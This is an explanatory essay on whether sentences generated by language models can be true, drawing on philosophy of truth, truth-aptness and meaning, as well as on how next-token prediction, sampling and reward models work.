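# Truth, Sentences and Next-Token Prediction in Language Models

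## Sentences, propositions and tokens

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next token is. Most tokens are words or parts of words. The model can produce sentences, answers and essays by adding one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing to give high probability to the token that actually comes next.

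People then read the output and judge it true or false. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, a model may produce "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which is true, or "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is false. The sentences differ only in the last word, and neither that word nor any other token in them is true or false by itself. Truth seems to belong to the whole sentence, but the model predicts tokens. Explaining how the two levels relate requires some vocabulary for both language and machines.

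### What can be true

Philosophers call anything that can be true or false a truth-bearer, and they call truth and falsehood the two truth values. In *Theories of truth*, David sorts the candidates into four groups: sentences or utterances, statements or assertions, beliefs, and propositions. He thinks it unlikely that any single feature explains what truth is for all of them.

Jack, who has missed lunch, is right when he says "I am hungry", but Jill, who has just eaten, is wrong when she says it. If the truth-bearer were the sentence type, meaning the repeatable pattern of words, the same thing would be both true and false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* makes this point with "I like chocolate" and describes one solution, which is to treat the particular occurrence as the truth-bearer. Such an occurrence, whether spoken, written or generated, is an utterance. Even "The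 capital of Australia is Canberra" can differ in truth from one utterance to another, since an utterance of it in 1920 would arguably have been false because Parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927.

Utterances are too few to account for every truth. A deck of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orderings, and speakers will never describe them all, though there is presumably a truth about each. Also, if only utterances could be true, a world without speakers would contain no truths, not even the truth that it had no speakers.

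A third candidate is the proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses and what different sentences can have in common. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "La capitale de l'Australie est Canberra" are different sentence types, and an utterance of the first is a different event from an utterance of the second, but English and French readers learn the same thing from them. The truth of a proposition also doesn't depend on linguistic convention. If English speakers had given the name "Canberra" to the city on Sydney Harbour, the English sentence would have been false, but the proposition it now expresses would still be true.

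Nominalists, who want as few abstract objects as possible, object to propositions because they have no place or time. Others complain that there is no clear test for whether two sentences express the same proposition or merely similar ones. Some also worry that the term "proposition" is given too many roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* lists four: primary bearer of truth value, object of belief, referent of a "that"-clause, and meaning of a sentence. It quotes the philosopher David Lewis's suspicion that the notion is a "jumble of conflicting desiderata". Most philosophers still find propositions convenient, and call a sentence true when the proposition it expresses is true.

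Finally, beliefs and assertions can be true or false. We call Jill's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia true, and we call her assertion true when she says so. The word "belief" can mean either the content, which is a proposition, or the state of Jill's mind that has this content. Likewise, "assertion" can mean either the proposition or the act of saying it. The difference between a content and its force, which is what someone does with the content, matters a good deal for language models.

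The choice among these candidates may matter little for theories of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truth, interpreted sentences, propositions, beliefs and assertions form a "tight circle", because each is meaningful and so can make a claim about how the world is. When a person speaks sincerely, all four are present. For example, Jill believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, utters a sentence that expresses that proposition, and thereby asserts it. A language model certainly produces a string of words, but separate arguments are needed to establish whether it also expresses a proposition, has a belief or makes an assertion.

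### Two uses of the word "token"

Philosophers and engineers use the word "token" in unrelated senses. The philosophers' sense is older and goes back to a 1906 paper by the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who pointed out that a page may contain about twenty occurrences of "the" although English has only one word "the". He called the repeatable word a type and each occurrence a token. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, illustrates the distinction with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two word types and four word tokens.

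In philosophy, a token of a sentence is a particular occurrence of it, so a philosopher who writes that "sentence-tokens are true or false" is defending the view that utterances are truth-bearers. An engineer may take the same words for an obvious mistake, because in engineering a token is an item from a model's fixed vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, mention the older usage in a footnote and now try to keep "token" for the output of the procedure that splits text into pieces. It is safest to use "token" only in the engineering sense and to call a particular occurrence of a sentence an "utterance".

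### How a model produces a sentence

Before a model can process text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens. Whole words would make poor tokens because Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and because in any language new words keep appearing as one reads more text, so a fixed word list will always miss some. Common tokenizers therefore build their vocabulary from statistics of letter sequences. Frequent English words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split into fragments. Since the splits are based on frequency, they need not match units of meaning. One tokenizer might keep "Canberra" whole and another might split it into "Can" and "berra", so a token need not be a word or express a claim.

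The model takes the sequence of tokens so far, called the context, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, use the context "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the context. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token. If the program draws "all", the model next gives "the" a probability of 0.77. These steps repeat until the text ends.

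Suppose a model is given the context "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.12 to "Sydney" and 0.08 to everything else (the numbers are invented). Sampling will then produce the true sentence about 80 times in 100 and the false one about 12 times. The same procedure produces both sentences, and it has not malfunctioned when it selects "Sydney", the less probable token.

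How often that happens also depends on choices made outside the model. The program can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, and then "Sydney" never appears. It can cut off the tail of unlikely tokens before drawing, as nucleus sampling does. Slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* show why one might want to: they contrast a sensible sentence about Paris with a continuation from the full distribution, "accordion Tuesday gravel". Or the program can change the temperature T. If s(w) is the raw score that the model computes for token w, the probability of drawing w becomes

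P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σᵥ exp(s(v)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the distribution stays as it was. At T = 0.5 every ratio between two probabilities is squared, so the odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney" go from about 7 to 1 to about 44 to 1. The false sentence becomes much rarer, though nothing that the model learned in training has changed.

The probability of a whole sequence follows from the chain rule of probability. For tokens t₁ to tₙ,

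P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Treat each word of the example as one token and ignore the full stop. If the six probabilities in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are 0.05, 0.001, 0.6, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.8, the product is about 7 in 100 million. With 0.12 for "Sydney" in the last place it is about 1 in 100 million. Both figures are tiny because a text can begin in so many other ways. A figure of this kind, the string probability, belongs to an exact sequence of tokens, and the French translation has a different one even though it says the same thing.

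A next-token predictor is also a model of whole texts. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) formalizes this. Repeated prediction gives the model a distribution over complete sequences, and one can measure the model's quality by the distance between that distribution and the one the training text comes from. Both are distributions over strings, so the comparison makes no reference to the things the strings describe.

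Working token by token does not rule out reliable truth. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that, by the chain rule, for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it. That includes a distribution which gives all its probability to true sentences. A familiar objection is that small errors build up. If each token has a 0.01 chance of departing from the one correct answer, the chance of at least one departure in 200 tokens is over 0.86. This objection concerns generation, where the model continues from its own earlier output. In ordinary next-token training, the model receives the real text up to each point. Whether it learns to predict accurately there is a separate question, which the chain rule does not settle because it guarantees only that a suitable predictor exists.

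### Inside the model, and how developers train it

A language model uses a neural network to turn incoming tokens into probabilities for the next token. The network is a large set of simple arithmetic steps that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how each layer updates the list at one position with information from other positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the numbers at "it" reflect the connection with "class". An activation is the list that the model computes at one token position in one layer. Like a token, it is neither true nor false, but it may carry information about the whole sentence so far. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers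 trained on activations.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token throughout an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions.

Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked the one they prefer, and finally on problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics. The last step can reward correctness directly, while the second rewards it only to the extent that the raters recognize and favor it.

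### Four separate questions

"Does a language model deal in truth?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Does the generated sentence have a truth value?
2. Does training give the model any reason to track truth?
3. Does any internal state of the model amount to believing a proposition?
4. Is the output an assertion?

These questions concern different things (a piece of language, a training history, an inner state, an act), but people often infer the answer to one directly from the answer to another.

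Even if a generated sentence has a truth value, very little follows about the system that produced it. A program that completes "The capital of Australia is" by picking at random from a list of ten cities that includes Canberra would, if its output counts as English, produce a true sentence in about one run in ten, with no training and nothing resembling a belief. Stone and Stojnić (2026) rely on this distinction between sentence and system in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They hold that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", as the chatbot Claude outputs it, expresses a true proposition, and that this requires no mind in the machine. They set aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. Their claim about the sentence needs an argument, because a string of tokens is not yet a proposition. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*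 (2025) notes that one must map the output to its propositional content before assessing its truth value.

Training that pushes a model towards truth does not show that the model has beliefs either. A manufacturer adjusts a barometer until its needle tracks air pressure, but nobody thinks the barometer has beliefs about the weather. Language models are more complicated, but tracking truth is still not enough to show that they have beliefs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) accepts that activations can be used to predict better than chance whether statements are true, which suggests that they carry information about truth values. It still treats credences, or degrees of confidence in propositions, as at best a plausible explanation of what the models can do. Nor does it follow that a model lacks beliefs if pretraining does not push it towards truth. Millière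 and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a system's pretraining on token prediction that it does nothing else. Post-training adds other goals, and a training objective does not fully describe what the resulting system does.

According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a false belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it benefits the person who holds it. Someone who wrongly believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant may cook with more confidence, but his belief is still defective. This standard doesn't apply to every state that represents something, such as a wish or a supposition. If a model did believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it could still output "The capital of Australia is Sydney" because a user wanted a wrong option for a quiz. The sentence would be false, but nobody would have asserted it.

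A speaker can also assert something without believing it, as liars do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on truth describes a widely discussed view that an assertion by its nature presents its content as true, so a false assertion is open to criticism even if the speaker meant to deceive. If a model's output is an assertion, it normally has a truth value, because to assert a proposition is to present it as true. It does not follow that the model believes the proposition, or that anything in its training favoured true assertions over false ones.

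## What makes a sentence capable of being true

Philosophers call a sentence truth-apt if it can be true or false. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is truth-apt even though it is false, while the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and the command "Move the capital to Sydney!" are not truth-apt. According to Hengst (2022), in *Expressing Moral Belief*, this definition is uncontroversial, but there is a dispute about which features of a sentence make it truth-apt. A truth-apt sentence can lack a truth value on some occasions. "He is bald" may be neither true nor false of a man who has lost about half his hair, but it would be true if he lost the rest.

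Much of the dispute over which sentences can be true or false developed in ethics. Some philosophers think that "Stealing is wrong" has the grammar of a statement but only expresses disapproval, much as booing does, and so is neither true nor false. Text from a language model raises a similar worry, because it has the grammar of a statement but may lack whatever else a sentence needs to be true or false.

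### Grammar and standards, or a link to belief

On the minimal account, whether a sentence can be true depends mostly on its grammar. Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, gives two conditions, syntax and discipline. Syntax requires that the sentence can be embedded in constructions such as negations, conditionals and reports of belief. Discipline requires that there are agreed standards for when its use is warranted. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" meets both conditions. One can say "It is not the case that the capital of Australia is Canberra" or "Jill believes that the capital of Australia is Canberra", and English speakers broadly agree on what would justify the claim. "Move the capital to Sydney!" fails on syntax because it cannot follow "if".

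Paul Horwich reaches a similar position by starting from a theory of truth. Howat's *Constituting Assertion* credits Horwich's book *Truth* (1990) with reshaping the debate. Horwich argues there that our concept of truth consists of little more than accepting every ordinary instance of "the proposition that p is true if and only if p". This view takes propositions for granted, so he needs a separate account of meaning. He explains the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it is appropriate to use it. Once use has given "The capital of Australia is Canberra" its meaning, the formula gives the condition under which it is true.

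Neither version mentions who or what produced the sentence. If a model's output counts as English, then "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are both truth-apt.

The embedding test has a weakness, however. Barker, in *Global Expressivism and the Puzzle of Truth-Apt Sentences*, points out that "You will leave on the train tomorrow" can be a prediction or an order, and that as an order it does not fit after "if". A minimalist cannot explain this by calling it an order, because the test was supposed to tell orders from statements. Speakers may actually embed whatever is truth-apt, in which case the account is circular. This is a practical problem for chatbots, because the same string, "You will now restart the router", can be an instruction or a forecast. The Canberra sentence is an easy case because it has no natural reading as an order.

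Jackson, Oppy and Smith (1994), in *Minimalism and Truth Aptness*, take no side on whether truth is minimal but argue that truth-aptness is not. On their view, a truth-apt sentence must be able to give the content of a belief, and this link is as much a commonplace about truth as anything Wright relies on. They have in mind theories on which ethical sentences, or sentences of the form "if A, then B", are not truth-apt despite their grammar. The link could support such a theory in ethics if assertions express beliefs, no belief can move anyone to act by itself, and "Stealing is wrong" expresses a state that can. The sentence would then not express a belief, so it would not be truth-apt even though it is grammatical.

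Wright replies that because philosophers still disagree about whether a belief can motivate by itself, it cannot be a commonplace that every assertion expresses a belief in that narrow sense. The commonplace is only that someone who asserts something professes a "commitment", which people can argue for, doubt and reason from. If some narrower class of commitments deserve to be called "beliefs", Wright thinks his opponents need to explain what that class is.

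A sentence can be true or false even if the person or language model that produced it does not believe it. A liar who says "The capital of Australia is Sydney" does not believe it, but what he says is false. A wrong option in a quiz is also false, even though the quiz writer does not believe it. Jackson and Pettit (1998) write in *A Problem for Expressivism* that sentences that express beliefs are true just when the beliefs they express are true, but this does not require the producer to hold those beliefs.

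Hengst's version of the account avoids this result. He argues that a sentence is truth-apt because there is a conventional way of using it to express a belief. It expresses a belief if convention ties it to a speech act that is sincere only when the speaker has that belief. A liar breaks the sincerity condition, but the convention still applies to his words. Jackson and Pettit (2003) likewise discuss truth-aptness in terms of what a community has agreed to use its words for. On this reading, the account requires that there be speakers of English who have beliefs, which there are, but not that the language model have any.

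So the two accounts agree about the Canberra sentence. They can disagree about "Stealing is wrong", but the disagreement is the same whether a person or a model produces the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more radical challenge in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that output has no literal meaning unless its producer has the right intentions. If they are right, a model's output is not a meaningful sentence of English, and neither account applies to it.

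### Content without assertion

Consider this argument:

1. If Sydney is the capital of Australia, then the Australian Parliament meets in Sydney.
2. Sydney is the capital of Australia.
3. So the Australian Parliament meets in Sydney.

The argument is valid, although its second premise is false. Someone who puts forward only the first premise does not assert that Sydney is the capital, and may know that it isn't. Yet the words "Sydney is the capital of Australia" must mean the same in both premises. Otherwise the argument would rely on an ambiguity, like one that uses "bank" to mean a riverbank in one premise and a savings bank in the next. The words therefore have the same content in both premises but different force, because the speaker supposes that content in the first and asserts it in the second.

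This is the Frege-Geach point, named after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. It is a problem for theories that explain the meaning of "Stealing is wrong" by the act of condemning theft, since a speaker who says "If stealing is wrong, then so is tax evasion" need not condemn anything. It also suggests that part of a sentence can be true or false. *Syntax, Truth, and the Fate of Sentences* argues on grammatical grounds that truth-aptness belongs to clauses, the structures that a verb like "believe" can take as its object.

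A clause can be false even when nobody asserts it. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false when it follows "if", although the speaker isn't asserting it there. This removes one reason for denying that a model's output can be true when nobody asserts it. But a person usually asserts the whole conditional, and the clause contributes to what she asserts, whereas a chatbot's output may involve no assertion, either of a whole sentence or of part of one.

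Fiction is a closer parallel. Wright suggests, without committing himself, that an actor only pretends to assert his lines, though what he pretends to assert is an ordinary truth-apt content. If a character in a play says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, neither the actor nor the playwright has asserted it, but a spectator can still point out that it is false. Wright also mentions "I name this ship the *Marie Celeste*", which is apparently used to make its content true rather than to assert it. His minimal account requires only that a form of talk have truth-apt contents, not that speakers normally use its sentences to assert them.

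Peter Hanks rejects the separation of force from content. As Barker reconstructs his reasoning, truth is a kind of correctness, only acts that commit someone to how things are can be correct in this way, and those acts are assertions. If so, only asserted sentences can be true or false, and a model that asserts nothing produces nothing true. Barker objects that correct assertion may require truth without truth itself being a kind of correctness. The clause after "if" in a conditional is also a problem for Hanks. He says that its assertoric force is present but cancelled, but if that force just is the commitment, cancelling it leaves no act that could be true.

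Michael Dummett's reply, in his 1959 article "Truth", is harder to dismiss. He considered the theory that calling P true is the same as asserting P, and observed that someone who learned the word "true" this way would already have to know what asserting P amounts to. He also argued that a list of the conditions under which sentences are true leaves out the fact that speakers aim at truth when they make statements, just as a list of a game's winning positions leaves out the fact that players try to reach them. On this view, truth makes sense only within a practice of asserting.

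Dummett's point requires that people make assertions with sentences like "The capital of Australia is Canberra", but not that every true occurrence of such a sentence be an assertion. Similarly, if chess pieces fall out of a box into a checkmate position, the position is checkmate because people play chess, even though nobody has won. English speakers do make assertions with these sentences, and a model trained on their writing produces the same sentences. The reply would have more force against a language used only by machines that never asserted anything.

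Barker accepts that unasserted sentences are truth-apt, but he objects to explaining this by saying that speakers could assert them or have a convention for asserting them. A sentence that someone *could* use to make an assertion seems to be only potentially truth-apt, just as a potential winner has not yet won. And a convention for asserting a sentence implies nothing about its content when speakers do not assert it. Barker instead explains the truth-aptness of unasserted sentences with what he calls proto-assertions, utterances that depend on the concept of assertion without being assertions. Whether a model's output could be a proto-assertion would depend on what producing one requires of the speaker.

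### Theories of truth and the capital of Australia

If the output is truth-apt, a correspondence theory is one account of what would make it true. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) defines this theory as the view that a statement is true if it aligns with an objective fact. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is true because of how Australia is governed, and the Sydney sentence is false because it aligns with no fact.

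Deflationists think that there is no such relation to investigate. Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, gives their two formulas:

- It is true that P if and only if P.
- "P" is true if and only if P.

They conclude that the traditional debates about truth are about nothing substantial. Their verdicts on the two sentences are the same as before because a correspondence theorist can use the second formula too. O'Leary-Hawthorne and Oppy note in *Minimalism And Truth* that one can accept this formula and still have a very robust conception of truth. Checking a chatbot's geography doesn't require settling this dispute.

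The choice may matter more in ethics. Wright holds that the concept of truth is thin but that the property it picks out may be substantial and may vary from one subject to another. He compares truth to identity, which obeys the same logical rules everywhere but does not always consist in the same thing. This is the table you bought last year because it is continuous with that table in space and time, but numbers have no such continuity. If truth varies in a similar way, the truth of "Stealing is wrong" might consist in its standing up to every further scrutiny by our own moral standards, while the truth of the Canberra sentence consists in a match with something outside those standards. The same would hold for a model's sentences.

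Consensus theorists such as Jürgen Habermas identify truth with what a community would agree on under ideal conditions. People who could consult all the records would agree on Canberra, so the verdict is again the same. The verdict can change if truth is identified with actual agreement instead.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, propose a consensus theory specifically for conversational language models. A model without senses, they argue, has contact with the world only through the people who supply its text and feedback. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to say the latter. They therefore reject correspondence as a theory of truth for such models and ground the correctness of an output in human feedback. Developers use the preferences that raters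 give in post-training to train a second model, the reward model, which should score the preferred response higher. For a prompt x, a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the quantity that training makes small is the average of

−ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If raters prefer "Canberra" and the reward model scores it 2 points above "Sydney", the loss is about 0.13. If it scores "Canberra" 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Arai and Tsugawa regard negative feedback as a sanction of the kind that enforces norms in a human community.

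This may be a good description of how a model acquires norms, but it is doubtful as a theory of truth. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Preferences can rank "Sydney" above "Melbourne", but no point on the scale separates true answers from false ones. Raters also reward clarity and politeness. If they all wrongly preferred "Sydney", the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would count as correct for that model despite being false, and as incorrect for a second model with better-informed raters.

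Wright's conditions rule this out. Any truth predicate for English must satisfy the second deflationary formula, and any two predicates that satisfy it must apply to the same English sentences. "Approved by this model's raters" does not satisfy it whenever the raters are wrong about Australia. Arai and Tsugawa describe the truths that reach a model through people as easily distorted, which makes little sense unless something other than the feedback determines what is true. They could require ideal raters who know all the relevant facts, but then their theory would again give the same result as the others about Canberra, and it would no longer be about the feedback that models actually receive.

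All these theories apply only if the output means something. The second deflationary formula is reliable only if the words in quotation marks mean what they mean outside them, so we must interpret the string as English before using the formula. In *Is Base-Jumping Wrong?*, Gert cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey's formula that an assertion or belief that something is so is true exactly when it is so. For accounts like this, Gamester separates the question of what makes a statement mean that things are a certain way from the question of what it is for things to be that way. In the example of Australia's capital, the second is easy to answer by looking at Australia. The first is much harder when a machine produced the words, and Ramsey's formula covers only assertions and beliefs, so we can't use it to decide whether other output is true.

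## Whether a generated sentence expresses a proposition

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's output never says anything definite. Their argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that a chatbot can produce a true sentence has to reject a premise:

1. An utterance expresses a particular proposition only if its producer has suitable intentions and beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and beliefs.
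3. Therefore, the output of a language model expresses no proposition.

If the conclusion is right, a sentence generated by a model is neither true nor false, whether it is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

### Bats, red glasses and a tall boy

Sentences that can express several propositions support the premise about intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and utters the sentence. Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat, and on that reading she is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people would still judge her utterance false. If so, her intention helped to settle what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to choose the other reading.

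Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the second sentence most naturally means that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita needs her red glasses to see far, we easily read it as about Sita. With other background knowledge, we could read it as saying that Maya was wearing Sita's glasses. If only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct, then nothing determines it when a model produces the words.

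What "Malik is quite tall" means depends on whom he is compared with. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, and boys his age average 102 to 109 cm. His babysitter, Sita, says something true if she means that he is tall for a five-year-old, but something false if she means that he is tall for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's output leaves the comparison unspecified unless the user's prompt supplies one. This exception is broad, because chatbots nearly always respond to prompts.

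These cases alone would show only that ambiguous or context-dependent output lacks a definite meaning, and the Canberra sentence seems to be neither. The argument for extending this conclusion to all sentences starts from the fact that a string of letters means nothing on its own. It could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and in some of them "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would mean something else. Conventions give the sentence its English meaning, but conventions vary, so "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. Something has to connect each utterance to one set of conventions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the speaker's intentions and beliefs do this. They accept that intentions are not enough, because Sita cannot use "boot" to mean part of a car in Toronto if she knows that nobody there will understand her.

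The boot example shows that something must make the connection, but not that only the speaker's state of mind could. Most replies to the argument propose that something else makes it.

The argument requires only implicit attitudes, since speakers rarely think about conventions and small children don't have the concept of one. Sita has a separate concept for each of the two words "bat", and she counts as implicitly intending the animal word because a thought containing the animal concept led her to speak. The premise about language models is therefore partly a claim about how they produce text.

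Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models lack even implicit attitudes of this kind. Tokens need not match units of meaning, so the model loses information about which units are meaningful. It also receives the same number for "bat" whether the text is about mammals or cricket. The same sort of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing inside it marks its data as language. Training rewards predicting tokens, so any resulting implicit beliefs would be about which tokens follow which. Sita remembers a subway line when asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, while a model only computes which tokens are likely to come next.

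The point about "bat" holds only for the input, because activations in later layers also reflect the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket". During training, its activations near "tennis" and "serve" move away from its activations near "din" and "banging", because the difference improves prediction. They cite evidence that trained models do encode fine-grained word senses. A model can therefore separate the two words spelled "bat", because its internal states differ between the two meanings and affect what it produces next. One can still doubt that these states are concepts of bats or rackets, since they may only reflect which words tend to appear nearby.

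### Learning from text that means nothing

People learn a great deal from chatbots, which would be surprising if the output meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with the example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita, who sees the trail, automatically reads it as English, even if she watched the ant make it. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she attributes to the trail "ersatz meaning".

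Users do the same with chatbots. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". She takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading answers her question and is more likely to teach her something. If she had read it another way, she would have chosen a less useful interpretation, but strictly she would not have misunderstood the output, since it has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how she gains knowledge this way, given that meaningless strings are not testimony.

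Pretence explains why the output seems meaningful, but it does not explain why the pretence so reliably gives readers correct information. If an ant's trail happened to spell out a sentence naming Australia's capital, the sentence would be right only by luck. Something about the model makes English a good language for reading its output, and a critic can say that the same thing makes English the correct language for reading it.

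Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that statistics are enough to explain a model's output. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model would plausibly learn the same weights from them and produce the same output. So, they argue, the model is sensitive to statistical stand-ins for meaning and not to meaning itself. This is a good objection to the view that a model's weights alone determine what its output means. It has less force against people who think meaning depends on where the words came from, since they would expect the same string to mean different things in the two communities.

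### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić reject the premise about intentions even for people. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She has said something false, and would lose the point in a quiz, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse a message he meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests a patient, she can fairly say that she followed the message, and it would be bizarre to tell her that it had no meaning.

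Stone and Stojnić explain what makes a sound or string a particular word without appealing to the speaker's intention. In standard models of speech production, a speaker's brain stores words as items in a network. A thought activates several related items at once, and the most active one determines what the speaker says. In a slip, the wrong item is the most active. Stone and Stojnić hold that the selected item determines which word the speaker has used, and that the item's causal history determines which word it is. On this view, "racket" for tennis and "racket" for noise are different words because the first goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the second was coined in Middle English.

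They think that language models also acquire words from text that contains them and select among these words when generating. The word a model selects has its conventional meaning, and no further intention is necessary. They compare this to a chess program, whose output counts as a move in chess although the program does not intend to follow the rules.

This account gives the expected result for Sita and the window, because the item she selected was the word for the animal. In that case the account is close to the idea of an implicit intention. The two differ when a speaker makes a slip and the word spoken doesn't match the thought that led to it. It seems right to say that the speaker who slips said something false about rats, and this counts against treating intentions as decisive.

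Pronouns are a harder case. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse, rather than the speaker's intentions, determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the second clause describes a result of the first, and Stanley if the two clauses describe parallel events. As evidence for such a rule, they cite "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Hearers think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense. If hearers were working out the speaker's intention, they should have no trouble taking "her" to mean Thatcher.

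Even if the rules settle the reference once we know how the clauses connect, something must still determine how they connect in a particular utterance. "She was wearing her red glasses" could describe what Sita saw or explain how she managed to see it. Saying which a model's output expresses would require evidence about which structure the model's processing selected. For some output there may be no answer, though the Canberra sentence does not have this problem.

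### Reference inherited from the training text

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an influential argument that models cannot learn meaning from text. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and what speakers intend to communicate. The training text contains only form, so a system that learns only to predict it has nothing from which to learn the relation.

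Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story about an octopus, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two castaways on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never come across a coconut on land, so Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, current language models often answer such questions plausibly, so the argument can't depend on poor performance. That leaves the intuition that even perfect answers from the octopus would mean nothing.

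Statistical analysis can, however, uncover properties that nobody labelled in the data. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of early word vectors, in which "king" was related to "queen" roughly as "man" was to "woman", although the text had no labels for gender. This shows that form carries information about meaning, but it doesn't yet connect the word "Canberra" to a city.

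Externalists about reference think that what connects a word to its referent can lie outside the speaker's mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report an example from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though her only belief about him is mistaken. She refers to him because she picked up the name from people who already used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer in the same way, because its training data are forms with a history of meaningful use, not bare forms, and this history secures the reference.

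The obvious objection comes from within externalism. Saul Kripke, who made this theory of names famous, held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, her use of it no longer refers to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that deferring to other speakers requires an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it.

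Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to do without the intention. He assumes that models have no mental states. On his reading, Kripke's requirement is meant to keep a learner's use of a name continuous with other people's. People usually ensure this continuity by intending to use the name as others do. Once they have learned the name, they need no new intention for each use, as long as they don't decide to use it differently. A model's design ensures continuity because training makes the model use words as the training texts do. When it outputs "Canberra", a chain therefore runs from that word through the texts to the people who named the city. The same string from a random letter generator would have no such chain.

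Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that the output refers but thinks Koch defends this in the wrong way. Koch chooses between requiring an explicit intention and requiring only that there be no contrary one. Green points out that an intention can also be implicit, like those that guide walking or eating. If a woman told us she had no intention of referring to anyone when she said "Barack Obama", we would begin to doubt she had referred to him. A theory about names and kinds of things also does not explain words such as "every", "not" and "must".

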